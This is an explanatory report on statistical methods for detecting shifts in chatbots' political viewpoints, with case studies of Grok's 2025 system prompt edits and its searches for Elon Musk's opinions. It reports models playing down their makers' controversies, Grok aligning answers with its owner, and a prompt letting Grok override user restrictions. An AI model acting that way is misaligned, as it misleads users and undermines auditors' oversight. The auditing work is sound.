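The vector test doesn't show how the chatbot's answers have changed. The p-value can be equally low whether the chatbot has moved left, moved right or only changed its formatting, for example by starting to use bullet points.

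A tester can fix much of this by reusing the same answers. A judge model labels each one as support, neutral or oppose, and the tester compares the share of supporting answers instead of the average vectors. The shuffling within questions stays the same. The result has a direction and a size, and a change in layout or tone shouldn't affect it unless it influences the judge. The vector test is still worth running, because it may catch a change in emphasis or choice of facts that leaves every stance label the same. If only the vector test finds a difference, someone should read the answers.

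Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, showed that comparing scores also detects changes caused by training. They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, then scored the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1. With up to 2,000 answers per run, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

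Their test also ignores differences smaller than a chosen tolerance. One way they set the tolerance was to measure how far the scores moved when only the sampling settings changed. A tester looking for political slant could instead set it to the shift in stance that a harmless edit to the system prompt produces.

Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Similarly, a stance test would miss a chatbot's slant if it appeared only in answers about the chatbot's owner and the tester asked no questions on that subject.

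Whether a model reasons before answering can also affect the result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned first, it answered like one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training set was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The tests measured traits such as self-interest, and the results may not hold for political views. Still, a stance test should cover both settings, because reasoning is easy to switch off where the product allows it.

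Scoring stance also adds a source of error, because the judge is a model that its provider can update. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, replaced one Gemini judge with a newer version and found that average scores rose by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter scoring prompt lowered some averages by as much as 0.23. Someone who scored last year's answers last year and this year's answers today could mistake either change for a shift in the chatbot. The easiest remedy is to rescore both sets in one session with one judge. For continuous monitoring, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers, so that any change in their scores shows that the judge has changed.

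### A claim about these questions or about the topic

Suppose a tester asks 20 questions about immigration, ten times each, before and after an update. Support rises from 40% of the 200 old answers to 55% of the 200 new ones. If the tester treats all the answers as independent, the usual test for two proportions divides the rise by its standard error, using the pooled share of 47.5%:

z = 0.15 / √(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.15 / 0.050 ≈ 3.0

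Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in 1,000. But the ten answers to one question resemble each other, and questions can respond differently to an update. So the tester also computes the shift for each question separately. The average is still 0.15, but suppose the 20 shifts have a standard deviation of 0.40. Then

t = 0.15 / (0.40 / √20) = 0.15 / 0.089 ≈ 1.7

With 20 questions, t must exceed about 2.09 to pass the 5% threshold. The p-value here is about 0.11, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 34.

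Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. The z of 3.0 supports only the claim that the chatbot now answers these 20 questions more favourably. Another 20 questions might have given a different result, so the wider claim that the chatbot has become more favourable to immigration needs the t-test, which is not significant here. Even a significant t would support that claim only for questions like the ones the tester drew from.

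The permutation test described above shuffles answers within each question, so it also supports only the narrower claim. To test for a shift across the topic, the tester can instead swap the labels "old" and "new" on all of a question's answers at once. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to assign the labels. Rewordings of a question don't count as extra questions. Kaplan wrote six versions of most questions but treated each group of six as a single unit, because the answers within a group are related.

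Ignoring this grouping can make results look far more certain than they are. In the example, the standard error calculated by question is 1.8 times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), which describes free software for such comparisons, cites work showing that the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends that researchers state which claim they are making. In its example from automated grading, three judge models had a reliability of 0.93 when treated as a sample of all capable judges, and 0.98 when the claim concerned only those three. Both figures are legitimate for their respective claims.

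Sometimes it is enough to show that the answers to particular questions changed. If someone suspects that a company changed its chatbot's answers to five well-known questions about its owner, only those five questions need testing. A headline saying that a chatbot has moved to the right makes the wider claim that its viewpoint has shifted.

The spread of the shifts also helps distinguish a general change from one confined to a few questions. If support had risen by about 15 points on every question, sampling variation alone would give a standard deviation of roughly 0.22, and t would be about 3. If four questions had risen by 75 points and the other 16 had not moved, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be close to 0.4. That pattern would suggest a change aimed at something the four questions have in common.

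The tester should then write new questions of the same kind and test again, since questions chosen because their answers changed will exaggerate the shift. In Kaplan, a first run showed no change in the overall score across seven traits but clear shifts in two of them. The main experiment then measured those two with newly written questions.

### Testing every week

Someone who tests 20 topics every week for a year runs 1,040 tests. At the 5% level, about 52 of them will indicate a shift even if the chatbot never changes. The same topic can also produce false alarms for weeks if every week's answers are compared with the same saved baseline and that baseline happens to be unusual. This pattern looks just like a lasting shift.

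Combining all the topics into one test would avoid most of the false alarms but could miss a change in a single topic. In one of Li's simulations, quality fell on only one topic. A monitor that pooled the topics raised no alarm at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did. So it's better to test each topic separately and correct for the number of tests.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the whole year, that gives 0.05 / 1,040, or about 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. A z-score would then have to exceed about 4.1, so the 3.0 in the example would no longer be significant. A permutation test would need more than 20,800 shuffles to produce a nonzero p-value below this threshold.

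Dividing the 5% threshold by only the 20 topics tested each week lowers it to 0.0025 and gives about 2.6 false alarms a year. Keeping the 5% threshold and repeating every test that raises an alarm gives the same rate, since only 5% of the false alarms should recur. The repeat needs fresh answers from both versions. The old version may be gone by then, so the tester should collect twice as many baseline answers as the first test needs and keep half for the repeat.

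A related mistake is to keep adding answers and rerun the test after each one until it gives a significant result. Li applied an ordinary z-test this way to streams of 1,200 items in which nothing had changed. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

Tests designed for continuous checking limit the false-alarm rate however often the tester looks at the results. They treat the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who bets that the chatbot has changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each new result multiplies it by some factor. The bets are fair, so if nothing has changed, the factor averages no more than 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the tester reports a change only if the wealth reaches 20.

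In the test by Richter and colleagues, each question multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

b and b′ are the scores of the old and new answers, and ε is the tolerance. The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier batches to distinguish the two versions by their scores. If the versions behave alike, the two φ terms cancel on average. If they differ, φ learns to detect the difference and the wealth grows.

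Li's version of the betting test raised false alarms on only about 3% of unchanged streams, but it can be slow to detect a real change. With the newer Gemini judge, it took a median of about 500 items to raise the alarm on one dataset and 555 on the other, where it also missed the change in ten of 60 runs. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes GLIDE, a software library that puts a similar limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm when someone tests in weekly batches.

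### How many questions, and which ones

As with a baseline, more repeats can't make up for too few questions. In the immigration example, each shift is the difference between two shares of ten answers, so sampling contributes at most 2 × 0.25 / 10 = 0.05 to its variance. The total variance is 0.40² = 0.16, so at least 0.11 comes from real differences between questions. Even with unlimited answers to the same 20 questions and the same average shift, t could not rise above 2.02, which is still below the threshold.

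The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d is roughly

n = (z₁ + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

where z₁ is the z-score the test must exceed and SD is the standard deviation of the shifts. The table uses the example's SD of 0.40.

| True shift in support | Questions for one test at 5% | Questions for 1,040 tests with the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 31 | 96 |
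| 15 points | 56 | 171 |
| 10 points | 126 | 385 |
| 5 points | 502 | 1,541 |

With only 20 questions, a single test at the 5% level would detect a real 15-point shift about one time in three. If a study of that size finds no significant shift, that is weak evidence that the viewpoint stayed the same. The confidence interval shows how large a shift the study could have missed.

Whether to add more questions or repeat each one more often depends on the subject matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that on tests of skills such as coding and mathematics, random variation between answers usually matters more than the choice of questions when the two models being compared answer the same ones. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing the models question by question and averaging several answers to each reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage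 points to between 2 and 4. The effect of an update may vary more across political questions, and a pilot run can show by how much.

The pilot should also compare two batches from the same unchanged version, which Kaplan calls a null test. If such tests show a difference more often than the threshold allows, something is wrong with the procedure.

The tester should fix the questions, the threshold and the scoring rule before seeing any new answers. If none of 20 topics has changed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold, so a tester who reports only the most striking topic may be reporting noise. Viral screenshots have the same problem, because people share them for their surprising answers. A screenshot is a good reason to run a test, but the test should not include the question it shows.

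### Detecting changes that nobody announced

To compare two versions of a model, a tester has to know when the version changed, and companies often don't say. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documents of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of the seven that run both a chatbot and an API discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot is using. The name of a model in an API can also stay the same when the model changes, as "deepseek-chat" did through ten documented releases over 19 months.

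*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one cheap way to detect such changes through an API. The researchers sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the log probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers used a permutation test to compare their averages. In experiments on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

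The researchers used these requests to monitor 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months, and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, including one to Grok 4 and none at OpenAI. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details, and xAI and one other provider did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities.

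A later method needs only the text of the reply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature τ, the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is exp((z₁ − z₂)/τ), where z₁ and z₂ are their raw scores. If the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. If an update then moves one score by 0.01, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.2 to 49.8, a change too small to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the ratio becomes about 22,000 to 1, and one of the tokens practically disappears.

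The researchers found such prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In an earlier 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they detected eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

Neither method can distinguish a change in viewpoint from a change caused by a new graphics card. They are useful for deciding when to run a stance test. Testing only when one of them detects a change means fewer stance tests, and so fewer false alarms.

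Both also cover only the API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes what was probably a change made only in the consumer product. In October 2025, responses from Grok 4's website scored between 10 and 92, with a mean of 33, on a prompt testing whether it would validate ethnonationalist pseudo-science. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, the scores were all between 70 and 75. The mean score through the API was 24.8 both times. Detecting such changes in a chatbot's website or app requires asking it the questions there on a regular schedule.

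### Saving answers before a model disappears

All of these tests require answers from the old version, which may be unavailable because companies regularly withdraw models. A retired model is sometimes available elsewhere for a while. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. However, another host may add its own filters or run a compressed copy, so its answers may differ from those of the original service.

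An archive should contain the full text of every answer, because a later tester may want to score it with a better judge. It should also record the exact question, any earlier turns of the conversation, the date, the model name, the settings and whether the answer came from the app or the API. If the chatbot searched the web, the archive should include the pages it cited. Without them, a later tester can't tell whether an answer changed because the chatbot changed or because the news did. If the old and new versions of the chatbot are both still available, asking them the same questions on the same day removes most of that uncertainty.

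Collecting such an archive can conflict with a company's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through clauses about competing products that may be broad enough to cover it. *You've Changed* (2025) proposes that developers share the work through community-run observatories that collect model outputs automatically. For political questions, this would give later testers a baseline they could no longer collect themselves.

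## How system prompts shift a chatbot's answers

When a test shows that a chatbot's viewpoint has shifted, the system prompt is the first thing to check, because it is the easiest part of the product to change. Companies edit prompts for many reasons besides politics. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prompts once allowed some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months prohibited graphic examples. The best-known political edits were made to Grok's prompts in 2025.

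### Why a few lines affect many topics

The model computes every answer from text that includes the system prompt, so a line about distrusting journalists is present even when a user asks about taxes, abortion or a baseball player's salary. Developers also train models to give the system prompt priority. Neumann and colleagues describe a ranking in which the system prompt comes first, the user's messages second, and the model's earlier replies and search results below both.

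The effect of an instruction in a system prompt also depends on how the model would have answered without it, so the same instruction can change the answers a lot on one topic and barely at all on another. Suppose an instruction triples the odds of a conservative answer to every question. (At a temperature of 1, this is the same as adding about 1.1 to that answer's raw score.) If the model was evenly split on a question, the conservative share rises from 50% to 75%. If it gave the conservative answer only 2% of the time, the share rises to about 6%.

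Real instructions shift answers by different amounts on different topics, and sometimes in different directions. During training, a model learns which opinions and styles tend to occur together, so a phrase in the prompt can bring out views that the prompt never mentions. In Kröger and Barkett's experiments, for example, instructions about conspiracy theories changed the answers to general political questions. The American Prospect (2025) cites such associations as one reason attempts to make Grok more right-wing cause problems.

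An edit to the prompt leaves the weights alone, so deleting the new lines should bring back the old behaviour.

### February 2025: a line about Musk and Trump

The week xAI released Grok 3, users posted screenshots in which it said Donald Trump or Elon Musk deserved the death penalty. xAI quickly added a line to the system prompt that stopped Grok from commenting on the subject, and promised a permanent fix once it found the cause, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

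On 23 February, users reported another new line, which told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line excluded unfavourable evidence from Grok's answers without stating an opinion about either man.

xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said that an employee had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, also quotes him as saying that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Users could find it because xAI let them read the prompt.

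By 13 April, after the line was removed, Grok 2 and Grok 3 had both stopped naming Musk and Trump when The Decoder asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. Both replied that the largest source was hard to identify, even when The Decoder reworded the question or followed up. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign of intentional change. That is plausible, but the two models could also have been drawing on the same new search results.

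### May 2025: South Africa in unrelated replies

On 14 May, Grok's bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about violence against white farmers, in response to unrelated questions. In one example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user asked the bot to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, and it discussed the claim and an anti-apartheid song. These replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

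xAI took more than a day to answer reporters' questions. It then blamed an unauthorised edit early that morning, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement in Gizmodo. The company said that the edit violated its internal policies and core values. It also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as IT-Online reported. xAI's public repository there covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

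An instruction about South Africa should affect a chatbot's answers only when a user asks about South Africa. Either this instruction lacked that condition or the model failed to apply it, and the topic came up in unrelated conversations.

A stance test might have missed the change, because a judge model could score the reply about Scherzer as close to neutral. The reply called the claim "highly debated" and cited groups on one side of it. The change was more obvious in how often the topic came up, so testers should also record which subjects a chatbot raises unasked.

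### July 2025: new instructions and extremist posts

The July changes followed a public complaint by Musk. In June, Grok had said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Grok's prompt already included an instruction not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media, according to Fortune (2025).

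The table combines the prompt changes that Neumann and colleagues took from xAI's repository with xAI's own statement and press reports.

| Date in July | Change to the bot on X |
|---|---|
| 6 | xAI adds lines telling Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased |
| 7, about 11 pm Pacific time | A code change brings back a set of outdated instructions, by xAI's account |
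| 8–9 | xAI suspends the bot's text replies and deletes the line on politically incorrect claims |
| 11 | xAI tells Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly |
| 12 | xAI adds a milder line saying that answers "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated |
| 15 | xAI deletes a line that allowed vulgarity, and adds one requiring "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok |

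On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a video game character. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this behaviour to the lines xAI had added over the weekend. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer.

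xAI gave a fuller explanation late on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The outdated instructions were live for 16 hours. By removing instructions and repeating its tests, xAI identified three lines as the main cause. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech.

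If this explanation is right, the extremism came from users, not from the instructions. The instructions had the highest priority, and they told the model to copy the tone of text that should have had lower priority. The posts would then be a side effect of bad instructions rather than an imposed viewpoint, although the instruction to distrust the media was certainly deliberate.

The timing fits xAI's account. Sixteen hours after 11 pm on 7 July is about 3 pm on 8 July, and the bot's text replies stopped that afternoon. xAI also restored a milder version of the "politically incorrect" line within days, which suggests that it didn't consider that line the main cause. The two sets of instructions may still have worked together. Outsiders can't check, partly because the line about offending people is missing from the published prompt history, as Willison (2025) noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal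 its system prompt*. xAI did not blame an unauthorised change this time, although Neumann and colleagues report that it did.

A prompt edit is easy to reverse, but deleting the instructions did not remove every effect of the episode, because public answers can return through search. According to Willison (2025), xAI said on 15 July that its newly released model, Grok 4, searched the web when users asked for its surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The company responded by instructing the model not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. Kröger and Barkett reproduce a later prompt that also includes an instruction for Grok 4 to reject its own earlier "inappropriate or vulgar" posts if they appear in search results.

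### The same questions under archived prompts

These incidents show what Grok posted after particular edits, but viral posts are a poor sample of its answers. The *New York Times* tested Grok more systematically in September 2025. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They ran the questions under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. They examined thousands of answers.

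If the model behind the API was the same in every run, its training can't explain a difference in answers between two prompts. But this design is not fully realistic, because the bot on X also reads threads and searches for posts.

Grok was asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer without "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that data and analysis linked the left to more violent incidents. When asked how many genders there are, it answered "potentially infinite" under the 8 July prompt. Under the 11 July prompt, it called this idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there are two.

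By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData (2025) quotes from the article. The *Times* saw the leftward moves as a possible sign of limits on Musk's ability to alter Grok's behaviour.

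The counts alone are weaker evidence of a general move to the right than they look. Even if 14 of the 41 answers moved left and all the other 27 moved right, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time by chance, assuming each answer was equally likely to move either way. The sizes of the moves could strengthen the case. The pattern by subject does strengthen it, since random variation would be unlikely to put most of the leftward moves in one area.

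Instructions meant to push Grok to the right moved some answers to the left, possibly because permission to be politically incorrect mainly made Grok more willing to take sides. On questions where its training had left it with a liberal lean, it would then have given a liberal answer instead of a cautious one. The effect may also have varied by topic because distrust of the media is more relevant to disputed facts about government than to moral questions about abortion. The published results can't confirm either explanation, but both are consistent with how prompts work. An instruction acts on associations the model already has, and its writer can't choose how it will change the answers on each topic.

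Musk complained of a similar problem on 12 July, writing that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative. He expected the next model to be much better. xAI also told users that it was working on a fix to the underlying model to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions (The Decoder, 2025). In both cases, the company treated the prompt as a temporary remedy and planned to change the model.

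The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is good evidence that the consumer bot's slant in mid-2025 came mainly from its prompt. The Decoder goes further and concludes that the slant resulted from deliberate editorial choices aimed at X's audience. The wording of the instructions supports this conclusion for topics such as the media. The conclusion is less convincing for answers that moved left, which probably nobody at xAI wanted.

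The finding applies only to the Grok models of that time. A year later, Timoneda measured a conservative lean on abortion in Grok 4.3 through the API. The consumer app's prompt can't easily explain that lean, so at least some of Grok's slant probably had another source by then.

### Prompted and trained characters under pressure

A user who suspects a slanted prompt can ask the chatbot to ignore its instructions and answer naturally. Whether this works depends on how firmly the prompt holds. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested this with three small open models and 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements to describe each character and then compared three ways of giving it to a model:

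- A system prompt listed the statements and told the model to express them.
- Activation steering added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it wrote, which pushed the text towards the character.
- Character training changed the weights. A larger model answered questions in character, and DPO trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then wrote 12,000 texts in character, most of them about itself, and trained on them.

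The researchers collected answers to 500 ordinary prompts. They then repeated the prompts with one of eight instructions added at the end, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They trained a separate program on the original answers and used it to identify the character from each new answer. If the program failed, the character had probably disappeared.

Characters created by prompting were particularly fragile, and the models often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Characters created by steering held up much better in two of the models but poorly in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B. Trained characters were the most robust on average, and the second stage of training made them more robust.

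In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual style. A trained model then took over the conversation and responded to "Tell me more." The first two rows of the table show how well the program identified the character in this second reply, measured by F1, an accuracy score where 1 is perfect. The last row comes from a separate comparison, in which a judge model chose the more coherent of two in-character answers.

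| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 after the first stage of training | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| How often the judge preferred the trained character to the prompted one | 89% | 93% | 57% |

Gemma's 57% has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is not clearly different from an even split. The judge was also the model that supplied the training answers, so it may have been biased towards text like its own. This possible bias doesn't affect the role-dropping test, which used a different program.

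The results may not fully apply to a political slant in a commercial chatbot. The largest of the three models has 8 billion weights, most of the characters are styles of speaking, and none is a political viewpoint. Some of the added instructions asked directly for a neutral tone, so a model that dropped its character was following the user's request. A system prompt that tells the model to distrust the media gives it no character to drop. A company can also write its system prompt to resist such requests from users. The Grok 4 prompt that Kröger and Barkett reproduce allowed the model to ignore users' restrictions on subjective political questions if those restrictions forced "a certain format or partisan response".

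A tester can still quickly check for a system prompt's influence by asking the chatbot to drop any role. If the slant then weakens, it more likely came from a prompt than from training. If it persists, the tester has learned little, because the slant could come from training or from a prompt that resists the request.

Training can also make a prompted viewpoint permanent. The larger model wrote the training answers with the character's description in its system prompt, but the researchers left that prompt out of the training data, so the small model learned to behave as though the prompt were always there. This took about 14 million tokens of text per character, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. Scores on general ability tests barely changed for the benign characters the researchers checked, so a drop in ability wouldn't reveal such training.

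### What happens as a conversation gets longer

A system prompt makes up a smaller share of the text as a conversation grows. A 500-word prompt is half of the text after 500 words of conversation, and less than 5% after 10,000. Its influence doesn't necessarily fade as a result, since models learn to give the prompt priority wherever it appears. But the user's arguments and the model's own earlier replies accumulate, and both can affect later answers.

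In the "Tell me more" test, one earlier answer in the ordinary assistant's style was enough to pull some of the partly trained models back towards that style. The same tendency could make the effect of a slanted prompt last, because later replies would tend to match the slanted early ones even if the prompt had lost influence.

Kaur's experiments suggest that users can also shift the answers away from the prompt by arguing with the chatbot. xAI's explanation for the July posts describes an extreme case, in which the prompt itself told Grok to follow the thread.

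None of these studies tests a political instruction over dozens of turns, so they can't show how long its effect would last. A tester with API access could measure this by asking the same question at the start of a conversation and again after 10 and 30 turns on unrelated subjects, with and without the instruction. The runs without the instruction are needed because answers can change during a conversation for other reasons, as Grok 3's did when Timoneda's scripted users pressed it.

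### Signs that a shift came from the system prompt

Outsiders usually have to infer a system prompt edit from its effects. Signs of an edit include answers that change suddenly, change on many topics at once, stay the same through the API, or quickly change back, but each of these can have another cause.

| Sign | Other possible causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The answers change suddenly | A new model or a change to the search tool | Look for a model release that day, and repeat the questions with search off |
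| Many topics change at once | Training with wide side effects | Look for a subject that comes up in answers to unrelated questions |
| The slant is missing from the API | Different filters, search tools or models in the app | Add the published prompt to the API and see whether the slant appears |
| The slant soon disappears | A return to an earlier model, or a new instruction that hides the behaviour | Ask about the subject indirectly, and test through the API |

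A shift on a single subject doesn't rule out the prompt, since the February line concerned only two people and one accusation.

The API comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because an app's prompt or filters can hide a model's lean. Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, reported in October that consumer chatbots refused to give political advice about the US elections, but that through the API, Grok favoured Republicans and GPT favoured Democrats. API results alone would have overstated the slant that app users saw, and tests of only the apps would have missed it.

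If a slant disappears overnight, the system prompt may not have caused it. The company may have deleted the instruction responsible, or it may have added one to suppress behaviour that came from elsewhere. xAI's line about the death penalty stopped the embarrassing answers before the company knew their cause. OpenAI similarly used a prompt update to reduce GPT-4o's excessive flattery.

The most direct evidence comes from running the same model with and without the suspected lines, as the *Times* did. This requires a complete prompt archive and API access to the model that the app used at the time. xAI's archive was incomplete in July 2025.

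## How search sources and guesses about the owner shape answers

A chatbot that searches the web can give slanted answers even if its system prompt is neutral. The slant can come from the searches it runs and the pages it reads, and both can change even if no one edits the product.

### How a slant enters without an instruction

When a product has a search tool, the model first writes one or more queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the software adds text from some of them to the conversation before the model answers. A query about a candidate's record on abortion returns different pages from one about their record on crime, and the ranking determines which pages' text reaches the model. If those pages are slanted, a faithful summary of them will have the same slant.

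Rankings can favour one side for reasons unrelated to politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes research on the Senate race between the Democrat Jon Ossoff and the Republican Mike Collins. Chatbots repeatedly cited Ossoff's campaign pages because they were detailed and clearly labelled. The same research found that Republicans had the advantage on the economy, because their arguments formed a more coherent message in the chatbots' answers. A campaign may therefore be able to improve how chatbots treat it just by reorganising its website.

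The mix of sources can also change suddenly. Reddit supplied 3.83% of ChatGPT's search citations in late July and early August 2026 but 0.52% by mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Promptwatch, the company that measured the drop, suspects that ChatGPT changed how it selects sources, but hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data. A change like this could shift political answers even if the weights and system prompt stayed the same.

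*ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that most answers to free, logged-out ChatGPT users don't use search, so search sources don't affect them. When ChatGPT does search, the model's own associations still matter. *Some Brands On ChatGPT’s Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) reports that brands ChatGPT rarely named without search also appeared less often when it searched, even if the pages it cited covered them.

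### Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts

In July 2025, users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports getting the same result on his first attempt, when he asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The Decoder reports similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment.

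The published system prompt didn't mention Musk. According to MacRumors, it instructed Grok to seek diverse sources representing all stakeholders. Willison suggested that the model had learned it was Grok, built by Musk's company xAI, and had inferred that it should hold Musk's view, so it looked for that view when someone asked for its own. A line of Grok's visible reasoning, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, fits this explanation: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered."

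xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, in a statement that Willison reproduces. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI responded by adding the line that requires "independent analysis" to the system prompt.

If this account is right, Grok could agree with Musk without being told to, as long as it had information about who owned it and a tool that could read his posts. The behaviour still gave Musk unusual influence, because a new post could change Grok's answer even if nobody changed the product. Outsiders can't confirm the account, though, because xAI's training could also have rewarded agreement with Musk, and a published prompt wouldn't reveal that.

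Grok didn't behave this way every time, and another user who ran the question got the opposite answer. One transcript shows that the behaviour can happen, but not how often. A tester can measure that by repeating many questions and counting the runs in which the chatbot searches for its owner's views. The tester can also compare "Which side do you support?" with "Which side should a person support?" If xAI's account is right, the first question should trigger more searches for Musk's posts, because only the first is about Grok's own opinion.

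Models can also favour their makers without searching. In a preregistered test, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. It found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI played down their own maker's controversies compared with those of other companies. The paper leaves open whether the developers intended this.

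A general instruction to be neutral may not help much. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) used system prompts to tell GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash that they were ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, or Gemini, trained by Google, then measured how often the answers favoured that identity. Adding an instruction to be neutral or unbiased barely reduced the preference. xAI's line may work better because it specifically names the people and companies whose beliefs Grok should disregard.

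### Opposite recommendations in 479 election races

A test before the 2026 US midterm elections gives the most detailed public evidence on search and political answers. The research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor. It asked about each race three times, using each company's API with web search on. The prompt gave only the name of the race, asked for one candidate and told the model not to hedge. The counts in the table come from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on Convovo's published data.

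| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

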